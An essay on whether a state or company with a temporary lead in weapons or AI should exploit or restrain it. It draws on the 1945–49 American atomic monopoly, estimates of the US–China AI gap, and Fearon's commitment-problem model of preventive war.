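# Whether the holder of a temporary military or technological lead should restrain or exploit it

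## What a temporary lead is and what its holder can do with it

In the summer of 1945 only the United States could build atomic bombs, and its leaders had reason to think this would not last. On 25 April, in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson (1945) had told Harry Truman that no other nation could catch up for some years, but that one eventually would. He thought this practically certain, because scientists in many countries already knew parts of the work and someone would very probably find cheaper ways to make the bomb. In the meantime, the United States could use the bomb against the Soviet Union or threaten to, try to stay ahead, or trade some of its advantage for an agreement that would still protect it once the advantage had gone.

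A state or company faces the same choice whenever it leads in a powerful technology and expects its rivals to catch up. A few American companies now face a version of it in artificial intelligence (AI), where leads are measured in months. The atomic case is still the natural place to start because influential people inside the state that held the monopoly seriously considered giving it up, which is rare, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. But it is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed its outcome, so they look for lessons more in the officials' reasoning than in the outcome.

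### The atomic monopoly, July 1945 to August 1949

The monopoly began at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert. The Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test* puts the yield at 21,000 tons of TNT, four times what most scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory had predicted. Eight days later, at the Potsdam Conference, Truman told Joseph Stalin in the vaguest terms that the United States had a new weapon, which Stalin already knew from his spies. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and within days Japan offered to surrender.

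Most of the diplomacy over the monopoly took place in the sixteen months that followed. On 15 November 1945 Truman, Attlee and King (1945), the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada, declared that no single nation could have a monopoly of such weapons, and proposed a United Nations commission to work out how to control them. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the proposals that came next. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, recommended an international authority that would control the materials and plants needed for bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a version of this plan at the United Nations on 14 June and added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, asked for the weapons to be banned first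 and for enforcement measures to follow.

The commission adopted the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Department of Energy dates the vote to the following day. The vote did not save the plan, which was effectively dead by early 1947. Throughout the talks, the United States kept making atomic bombs while the Soviet Union tried to develop its own.

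On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. It did not announce the test, but a few days later an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters. When Truman (1949) announced the test on 23 September, he said that the development of atomic energy by other nations "was to be expected". Burr (2009) notes, however, that American intelligence had named mid-1953 as the most probable date, nearly four years after the test took place.

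### The terms of the debate

A lead here means an advantage in some capability that its holder expects rivals to match. The leader is whoever is ahead, and the follower is whoever is trying to catch up. The handiest way to measure a lead is by the time between the day the leader first has the capability and the day the follower does. By that measure, the American lead in atomic bombs was four years and six weeks. The figure depends on which capability one picks. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, so the American lead in usable arsenals lasted longer than the lead in having a bomb at all.

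A monopoly is the extreme case of a lead, in which the followers have none of the capability. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1945. No AI company has one today, because the leader's competitors sell somewhat weaker versions of the same thing.

Preventive war is often confused with pre-emptive war, and deterrence with compellence. A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive war to counter an attack it thinks is imminent. Bombing a half-built reactor that might yield a weapon in five years is preventive, while bombing aircraft as their crews load them for a raid is pre-emptive. A temporary lead creates a motive for preventive war in particular, because the rival will never again be so weak. Deterrence uses a threat to stop a rival from acting, as when a government promises to retaliate for any invasion of its allies.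 Compellence uses a threat to make a rival change what it is already doing, for instance to withdraw an army or open its laboratories to inspectors.

The largest claim for a lead is that it could bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep that position. Keeping it is the harder requirement. A state with a few atomic bombs and a four-year lead may be far stronger than any rival but still lack a decisive advantage if it cannot stop the follower from building its own. Some people expect AI to provide this kind of advantage, but others dispute it.

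A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, far too many for a person to choose by hand. Its developers start with more or less random values, then use an automatic procedure to adjust them repeatedly until the program is good at predicting an enormous quantity of text and other data. In later stages they reward it for carrying out tasks correctly. A training run is one such job from beginning to end, and a large one can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so a frontier model of one year may be ordinary the next. When people say that a company leads in AI, they usually mean that its best model can do things that competitors' models will only do after further training runs.

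### Six options

The holder of a lead can attack its rivals, threaten them, extend the lead, share or renounce it, keep it while promising how it will be used, or slow down to make the technology safer. All but the last had advocates in the early atomic years.

Attacking means destroying a rival's programme, or the rival's ability to run one, before it produces a weapon. A Dialogue Review article retelling an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that the mathematician John von Neumann, and at times the philosopher Bertrand Russell, supported preventive war in this period. An attack might end the competition outright, but with the weapons of the 1940s it also meant bombing cities.

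The holder of a lead may be able to get some of the same gains through threats, without going to war. James Byrnes, who became Truman's secretary of state in July 1945, wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviets "more manageable", as the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control* paraphrases him. Stimson was also drawn to the idea. At Potsdam that month, according to his memorandum in the army's files, he suggested looking for ways to use the American "head-start", and the Russian wish to share in the discovery, to bring about change inside the Soviet state. By September he had given this up. In the letter accompanying his next proposal (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*), he wrote that the bomb could not serve as "a direct lever" for such a change, and that demanding it would cause enough resentment to make it less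 likely.

A leader can also focus on staying ahead, by moving faster or by holding followers back. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, argued for this in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), writing that if the United States continued to lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer". Secrecy was part of the effort. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain and the United States had each promised to tell no third country about the bomb without the other's consent.

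Sharing and renouncing both give up the lead. Sharing gives the follower the capability, or the knowledge behind it, while renouncing leaves no one with the capability. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, senior administrators of American war science, leaned towards sharing. In the autumn of 1944 they proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international body, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military facility in the world. Stimson's plan of September 1945 was closer to renunciation. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and it might lock up its existing bombs if all three governments agreed not to use one without the others' consent.

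A more modest option is for the leader to keep its knowledge and factories but promise to limit itself in a way that others can see. Bush and Groves worked out such a plan in November 1945, when Byrnes asked them what to do with the bombs during negotiations. As the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* describes it, the United States would keep producing bomb material for the time being. At a suitable point in the talks, the president would announce that the country was making no more bombs. It would store the material as metal bars for future power stations, and international inspectors could eventually check it. According to a text of the proposal in the State Department's files, the material would be "unavailable for atomic bombs without a period of preparation", so the country would give up very little except surprise.

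Slowing down for safety means using part of the lead to make the technology less dangerous to everyone, including the leader. This option was hardly considered in 1945. Stimson proposed halting work on the bomb, but his aim was to head off an arms race, and he would halt only if others did too. The option is much more prominent in AI. A company six months ahead could delay its next training run by three months, test its current model, fix any problems it finds, and still be ahead.

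Exploitation here means using a lead to gain at rivals' expense, whether by attacking them, threatening them or extending the lead. Restraint means choosing not to use the lead to the full, by sharing or renouncing it, binding oneself or slowing down. The line between the two is not always clear. A leader may extend its lead to have time to spend on safety later, and a leader that offers to renounce its weapons on terms the follower is sure to refuse has shown little restraint.

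Governments rarely choose just one of these options. The Interim Committee, a group of top officials whom Stimson had gathered in May 1945 to advise on the bomb, tentatively decided that the United States should keep its superiority while pursuing agreements with the Soviet Union. In the declaration of 15 November, Truman and his colleagues offered to exchange basic science with any nation that reciprocated, but held back the industrial details until there were safeguards that others could not evade.

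But some options undermine each other when combined. Stimson argued against Byrnes that nobody can win a rival's trust while negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", as he put it in September. He expected the Soviets to grow more suspicious and work harder on a bomb of their own, which would make the lasting agreement the United States needed less likely. Order also matters, because a government that threatens first and offers partnership later has given the other side grounds to doubt the offer, while one that starts by handing over its secrets cannot take them back if the talks fail. Delay does harm too, because an offer to give up an advantage is worth less with every month that the advantage shrinks.

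### Danger from rivals and danger from the technology

Arguments about leads often conflate two fears. A leader may fear what a rival will do with the technology, or that the technology will harm everyone, including its owner. The danger from rivals depends on who has the technology and what they want, while the technology itself could be dangerous even if the leader had no rivals, depending on how it behaves and how carefully people handle it.

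On the night of the Trinity test, the physicist Enrico Fermi tried to break the tension by taking bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether the fire would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. He was joking, but the bet illustrates the second fear, because a burning atmosphere would have killed Americans along with everyone else, and no lead over the Soviet Union would have made it less likely.

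After Trinity that worry was gone, and people mostly feared that somebody would use atomic bombs. Stimson saw a broader danger. He told Truman in September that the United States could rely on "the old custom of secrecy and nationalistic military superiority" if the bomb were merely another weapon. But he thought it was the first step in a control over nature too dangerous for the old habits, and he had told the Interim Committee that it might be "a Frankenstein which would eat us up". Even so, the disasters he described all depended on a human decision: a small nation builds a bomb in secret and strikes without warning, or an arms race ends in war. The atomic monopoly therefore provides plenty of evidence about danger from rivals but rather little about technology that harms even a careful owner.

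Some AI experts mainly fear that a rival will gain the lead, while others fear the technology itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company to build it to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of it. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its builders will be able to control it. If control is feasible, the danger is in coming second, but if it is not, the winner only reaches disaster first, even if it has crippled every competitor. Adherents of a third doctrine, replacement, expect AI to take over much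 human work without overturning the balance of power or ending civilisation. For them a lead is mostly a commercial matter, though some still worry about concentrated wealth and power.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on which danger is larger. Suppose a leader is one year ahead in building a powerful system. If it finishes at once, there is a chance *p* that the system causes a disaster for everyone. A year of safety work would halve that chance but use up the lead, so the rival would finish at the same time. Suppose also that a rival that has caught up has a 10 per cent chance of deliberately causing an equally bad disaster, while a rival still a year behind can do no harm.

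If *p* is 4 per cent, going ahead carries a 4 per cent risk of disaster. Waiting cuts the accident risk to 2 per cent but adds a 10 per cent risk from the rival in the remaining 98 per cent of cases, for a total of about 12 per cent, so the leader should go ahead. If *p* is 40 per cent and everything else stays the same, going ahead carries a 40 per cent risk and waiting carries 20 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 80, or 28 per cent, so the leader should wait. The two risks are equal when *p* is about 18 per cent.

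The calculation for waiting makes the generous assumption that the rival's system ends up as safe as the leader's. If the rival skips the safety work, its system still carries a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and the danger of deliberate harm raises the total to at least 46 per cent. Waiting is then worse than going ahead, even though the technology is still a larger danger than deliberate harm. An agreement under which both sides stop for a year would be better than either. The leader would keep its lead, the safety work would get done, and the risk would fall to 20 per cent, or to 2 per cent in the milder case.

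All of that depends on the rival really stopping. Stimson's offer of September 1945 had the same weakness. He told Truman that the United States would be "gambling on their good faith" and that the Soviets might make bombs a little sooner than they would have without the offer.

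## How long leads last and how they are lost

Stimson could not say how much sooner the Soviets would build an atomic bomb, because nobody in Washington knew how long they would take in any case. Yet every American option depended on how long the monopoly would last. A government that expects two years of monopoly has to threaten or bargain at once, while one that expects twenty can try several approaches in turn.

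### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

General Groves had fuller access to the facts of bomb-making than anyone else, and in the autumn of 1945 he gave three different forecasts of how long another country would need to build a bomb. The historian Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares them. In September Groves told the War Department that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industry, or seven to ten years at an ordinary peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need between five and twenty years, depending on how hard it tried and how little it cared about secrecy. In November he told the Senate that a completely secret Soviet programme would probably take fifteen to twenty years, more likely twenty.

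Many of the physicists expected a shorter wait. Leo Szilard told Congress that the wait might be six years, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five, or 1951. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in April 1948 that he did not expect a Soviet bomb for a long time. That September the CIA made its mid-1953 forecast but said the Soviets might succeed as early as mid-1950. A 1949 intelligence report gave much the same dates, according to an essay on nuclear proliferation in Asterisk magazine.

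Groves had good reasons for his long forecasts. He knew, as most commentators did not, that a trust under his control held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that a country ruined by war could build a nuclear industry. Gordin thinks he was right about the obstacles, since uranium and heavy industry delayed the Soviets more than physics did. But Groves wrongly assumed normal circumstances. Stalin could deprive the civilian economy to supply the bomb programme, strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe, and send prospectors across Central Asia for uranium, which turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it. The physicists' forecasts were closer partly by luck, because they estimated how long the science would take, which was the one part of the work that terror could not speed up.

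Groves also seems to have left Soviet espionage out of his forecasts, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union who could have corrected him. Interests also influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, expected a Soviet weapon soon, while the Navy, which feared losing its relevance, expected one late.

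Most people who forecast when the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb never said exactly what they were forecasting. "Five years" might mean five years to a working reactor, to a first test, or to a stockpile and the aircraft to deliver it. People who said five years in 1945 could therefore say it again in 1947 and 1949. Their agreement was reassuring, but they had reached the same number for different and sometimes contradictory reasons.

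### How followers catch up

A follower knows from the start that the technology is possible, which the leader did not know. Before Hiroshima, a government that paid for an atomic programme risked spending a fortune on something impossible. The research organisation Epoch AI suggests that AI laboratories benefit from such "four minute mile" effects, named after the running record that seemed out of reach until one man broke it. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers also learn from a success where to invest. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022.

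Espionage can give a rival technical details it lacks. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other agents inside the Manhattan Project gave the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. But the Soviets still had to find the uranium and build the reactors. A thief could get more from an AI company, because the numerical settings of a trained model, called weights, fit in a computer file. Anyone who copies the file and has the chips to run it has the finished product.

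Much knowledge spreads without theft. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the bomb project that showed outsiders which general approaches had worked. AI researchers publish papers, change employers and talk to one another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists blog posts and San Francisco house parties among the ways ideas spread. Ideas also flow from China to the United States, because Chinese companies publish methods that American ones can use.

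A follower can also copy the leader's product. In AI the main method is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies spend more than half their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems repeatedly and learns from its successes. A company that collects the resulting answers can skip much of this trial and error. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

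Matching a frontier model takes far more data, and Chinese companies have gathered it on a large scale. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that early in 2026 the American company Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

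But copying has limits. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) argued that distillation can improve a model only up to a point and that Chinese laboratories have also made real advances themselves, especially in using scarce chips efficiently. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese press account that he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever take a company past the leader.

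Finally, a follower can buy or take what it cannot make. Stalin got German specialists as well as factories. Chinese laboratories rent computing power abroad and use smuggled American chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think-tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, but ten times as much if it continued at its usual rate. Followers can also pay less by waiting. According to ChinaTalk, leading companies pay a premium for new training data and practice tasks, which suppliers sell to others far more cheaply some months later.

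ChinaTalk calls the use of a leader's ideas, outputs and proven methods "drafting", after the way cyclists ride close behind one another to reduce wind resistance. A follower that relies on drafting may slow down when the leader does.

### What slows followers down

Control of a scarce material preserves a lead until the follower finds or makes its own supply. Groves's uranium trust hampered the Soviets for several years. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Chan writes that Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits and have to use older ones, which yield fewer working chips at a higher cost. The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI. But the restrictions have pushed China to build its own industry. Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but domestic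 companies had 41 per cent of it in 2025.

Some knowledge never gets written down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that bomb design depends partly on judgement that people acquire by working alongside those who already have it. A design on paper is therefore worth less than it seems. Even Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until October 1952, though this was partly because it was short of money. In AI, this kind of skill moves when researchers do, and so far most have stayed put. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

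In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how far an armed force must change its training, careers and habits to use it. If an innovation needs money but little reorganisation, rich rivals adopt it fairly soon. Nuclear weapons roughly fit this pattern, because existing air forces could carry them. Aircraft carriers required both money and a navy willing to rebuild itself around aircraft, so the leaders in carrier warfare kept their advantage for much longer.

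The theory also applies to leaders, because they must absorb what they invent. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model. That is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI, so a rival with a slightly worse model and quicker procurement could field its system first.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) put more weight on the difficulty of making the weapon at all. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* argues that imitation has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could match a new British battleship quickly because its industry already had most of the necessary skills. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. Despite extensive cyber espionage, China did not bring its J-20 into service until 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior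 to the F-22. So many parts of a modern fighter affect one another that stolen drawings leave most of the hard problems unsolved.

That argument fits chipmaking well but AI models less well. A frontier model is extremely complex, but its owner, unlike an air force with fighter jets, sells access to it. Rivals can then train their own models on its answers.

To catch up, a follower must also want the technology. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Asterisk essay attributes this mainly to governments that weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. That helps a leader little if its main rival is determined to get the technology, as Stalin was. China's aims in AI are less clear. Chan says that its policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government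 than about building the most capable model, so part of the gap may come from different priorities.

### Four leads in weapons

The table compares the atomic monopoly with three other leads, each of which its holder pursued to stay ahead of a particular rival.

| Capability | Leader's first | Follower's first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship in service | Britain, HMS *Dreadnought*, December 1906 | Germany, SMS *Nassau*, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
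| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 4 years 6 weeks |
| Two-stage thermonuclear device, first test | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 3 years 3 weeks |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads, first deployment | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1974–75 | 4 to 5 years |

The American thermonuclear lead is harder to date than the atomic one because its length depends on the milestone. The Americans tested a two-stage device in November 1952, three years before the Soviets did. The lead was only nine months if one counts the Soviet bomb of August 1953, which drew part of its energy from fusion but used a cruder design that could not be scaled up in the same way. The Soviets were the first to drop a two-stage bomb from a plane, in 1955. The American device of 1952 was far too heavy for any aircraft, and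 although the Americans tested portable designs in 1954, they did not drop a two-stage bomb from a plane until May 1956.

### How far ahead American AI is

Most measurements of the AI lead are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best model. The forward-looking gap matters more to a leader deciding what to do next, but estimating it requires a forecast, which has the same problems as Groves's.

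By the backward-looking measure, China is usually about seven or eight months behind. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, using nine tests in fields including mathematics, software engineering and cyber operations.

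Other studies compare open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, with closed ones, which stay on their owners' computers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a gap about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This lag shows how soon a capability becomes available outside its owner's control, in any country. This comparison overlaps with the one between countries because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. NDTV reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models match closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025.

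Claims that the lead has vanished tend to rest on scores, which don't measure time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford University's finding that the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. The figure comes from leaderboard ratings, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model about 40 fewer (Caixin Global, 2026). The ratings are based on people choosing between two anonymous answers. As in chess, only the difference between ratings is meaningful, so expressing it as a percentage of 1,503 makes it look small for no good reason. If the scale works as it does in chess, a 40-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

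The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a similar figure from October, when DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The maximum score is 100, and scores tend to bunch together as models approach a test's maximum, so a two-point gap could represent many months of work.

Estimates of the gap also depend on whether the test questions are public. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese laboratories teach to the test, possibly without meaning to. CAISI included two tests with private questions, which may help explain why its estimate is longer than some others.

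The timing of an estimate can also mislead, because capabilities jump when companies release new models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at one kind of coding, and the title of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the excitement. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a broader index that month, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September. Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, since American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which brings its estimate to nine months. The Cipher Brief's article puts the gap at only two to three months but does not say how it was measured.

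The newest account, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), says that the gap may grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A widening gap would make sense if distillation has been as valuable as some analysts think. The Institute for Progress, in an estimate described by ChinaTalk, puts the computing power of leading American laboratories at about 16 times that of Chinese ones. It estimates that this alone should put the American laboratories 13 months ahead, but that distillation cuts the lead by about six and a half months. The evidence for the distillation figure is thin. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects distillers to find ways round them.

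Another reason a large advantage in chips gives a short lead, according to AI Futures Project, is that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, so no single American laboratory can use the whole national advantage.

### From months to capability

Seven months sounds trivial beside four years of atomic monopoly, but its value depends on how fast the technology improves. If some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, and the follower moves along the same path some time later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

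2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

One such measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, which is close to the recent pace, a six-month lead is one and a half doublings, or a factor of about 2.8. When the leader's model can complete an eight-hour task, the follower's can then complete one of just under three hours. If the length doubles every twelve months, the same lead is half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4, and the follower's model can complete a task of nearly six hours.

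The formula can also convert an advantage in resources into time, though nobody knows very well how much time a given advantage in chips is worth. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so it is worth 13 months only if progress is equivalent to doubling that power every three and a quarter months. Astral Codex Ten puts the value of a tenfold advantage at one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months.

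A factor of 2.8 in task length does not mean 2.8 times the military or economic power. The extra length may make little difference, or it may carry the leader over a threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended computers without human help. If it does, the number of months before a rival also crosses the threshold matters more than the formula. The atomic bomb was such a threshold, but The Cipher Brief's article denies that AI has any single one that would confer a decisive advantage.

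### Whether a lead in AI can widen itself

Unlike an atomic bomb, which is no help in designing a better bomb, an AI model that writes software may help in designing a better model, because AI research is largely software work. The leader would then have the best assistant for building the next model, which would be an even better assistant.

Suppose AI research speeds up until capability doubles every two months instead of every four. A follower that repeats the leader's path exactly six months later is still six months behind, but by the formula the leader's advantage has grown from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of eight. If the follower also lacks the chips to run as many AI researchers, it progresses more slowly than the leader did, and the lead grows in months as well. Astral Codex Ten describes an extreme scenario in which American models reach superintelligence while Chinese ones are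 still approaching it, and an ordinary lead of a year or two decides the contest.

But followers can automate research too. CNAS (2026), an American security think-tank, notes that the Chinese company MiniMax claims its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. There is a better reason than a company's own claim to doubt that automation will protect a lead. ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese laboratories have had the most success following the leaders in programming, which is the skill that automated research needs. A company can hide its model's reasoning from customers, but anyone who uses the model to write code sees the code and many of the steps that produced it, and can run the code to check whether it works.

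The measured gaps also provide no evidence that a lead helps the leader extend it. The British estimate shrank between 2025 and 2026, while AI was becoming more useful to programmers, and Ahmed attributes the expected widening to restrictions on chips and copying. But these figures come from a period when people still did or directed most of the research, and the pattern could change once AI does more of it. The leader might also stop selling its best models and use them only for its own research, which would leave followers with less to copy just as the models became most useful.

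## Attacking before the rival catches up

A state that expects to lose its lead may decide to fight while it can still win, even if neither side is aggressive or mistaken. This is puzzling because war is wasteful. If two governments agree that one of them has an 80 per cent chance of winning, they could divide whatever they are quarrelling over roughly four to one and avoid the deaths and expense of a war.

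In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One reason is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength, so each misjudges what the other would accept. Another is the commitment problem, which Fearon argues is the cause of preventive war. Both sides may prefer a bargain to war, but the side that is growing stronger will later have reason to break the bargain, and no court or police force can make it comply.

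### Why a good bargain can fail

A two-period version of his model shows how this works. In each period there is a prize worth 1, such as control of a disputed region. The leader would win a war today with a probability of 0.9, but by the next period the rival will have caught up and the leader's chance will be only 0.4. Both sides value the next period at 0.9 times as much as this one. A war costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. If the leader attacks now, it can expect

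0.9 × (1 + 0.9) − 0.1 = 1.61.

If it keeps the peace, the most it can have today is the whole prize, or 1. In the next period the rival could win a war with a probability of 0.6 at a cost of 0.1, so it can expect 0.5 from fighting and will accept nothing less. The leader can then keep at most 0.5, so peace is worth no more than

1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45.

So the leader attacks, even if the rival offers it everything today. The figure of 1.45 also overstates the value of peace. In Fearon's model the rising state makes the demands, and it would then leave the leader only the 0.3 that the leader could get by fighting, which lowers the value of peace to 1.27.

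Both sides would do better with a different deal, in which the leader takes the whole prize today and three quarters of it in the next period. This would be worth 1.675 to the leader and 0.225 to the rival. The rival would accept, because it can expect only 0.09 from a war today. But once it is stronger, it could get 0.5 by fighting and would no longer settle for a quarter of the prize. The leader can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the rival's promise to accept a quarter later.

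The result depends on the values chosen. If the leader's chance of winning falls no lower than 0.58, peace is at least as good for it as war. With the other values unchanged, the leader prefers peace unless its present chance of winning is above about 0.82. It also prefers peace if each side's loss from fighting is 0.19 instead of 0.1.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general rule. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, in a single period, than the bargaining surplus, which is whatever remains to divide after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In the example the surplus is the 0.2 that a war would destroy. The value to the rival of being able to fight rises from 0.09 today to 0.45 in the next period (0.5, discounted), a shift of 0.36, so no deal can hold. When a permanent shift happens all at once and both governments care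 a great deal about the future, war is certain if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the change in the probability of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A lead that shrinks a little each year is therefore less dangerous than one that disappears in a single step, as a monopoly on a decisive weapon might.

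In this account the leader attacks because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept when the rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later. This can happen even if both governments understand each other's intentions perfectly. Fearon argues that the rising state could avoid war by giving away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains for this reason. Powell adds that a state may also fight because deterring a rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once.

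It is less clear how often this logic causes wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. In his reading, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Their fear made them more willing to risk a war, but other causes were also needed to start one. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence, in which the state that is behind might be the one tempted to attack.

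### When the leader cannot see the rival's programme

The example so far assumes that the rival grows stronger automatically. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments choose to make. If the leader can see the investment, the threat of preventive war is enough to stop it. In the example, the leader would immediately attack a rival that openly started a weapons programme, leaving it with 0.09 minus the cost of the programme. Without a programme, the rival could get the same 0.09 from a leader that wanted to avoid the cost of war. The rival therefore does not start one, and no war happens.

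A rival may hide its weapons programme, hoping to finish before anyone notices, and a leader that knows this may strike without proof. A reply on the blog Duck of Minerva explains that the rival's investment takes time to add to its strength, and that the leader can attack during that time.

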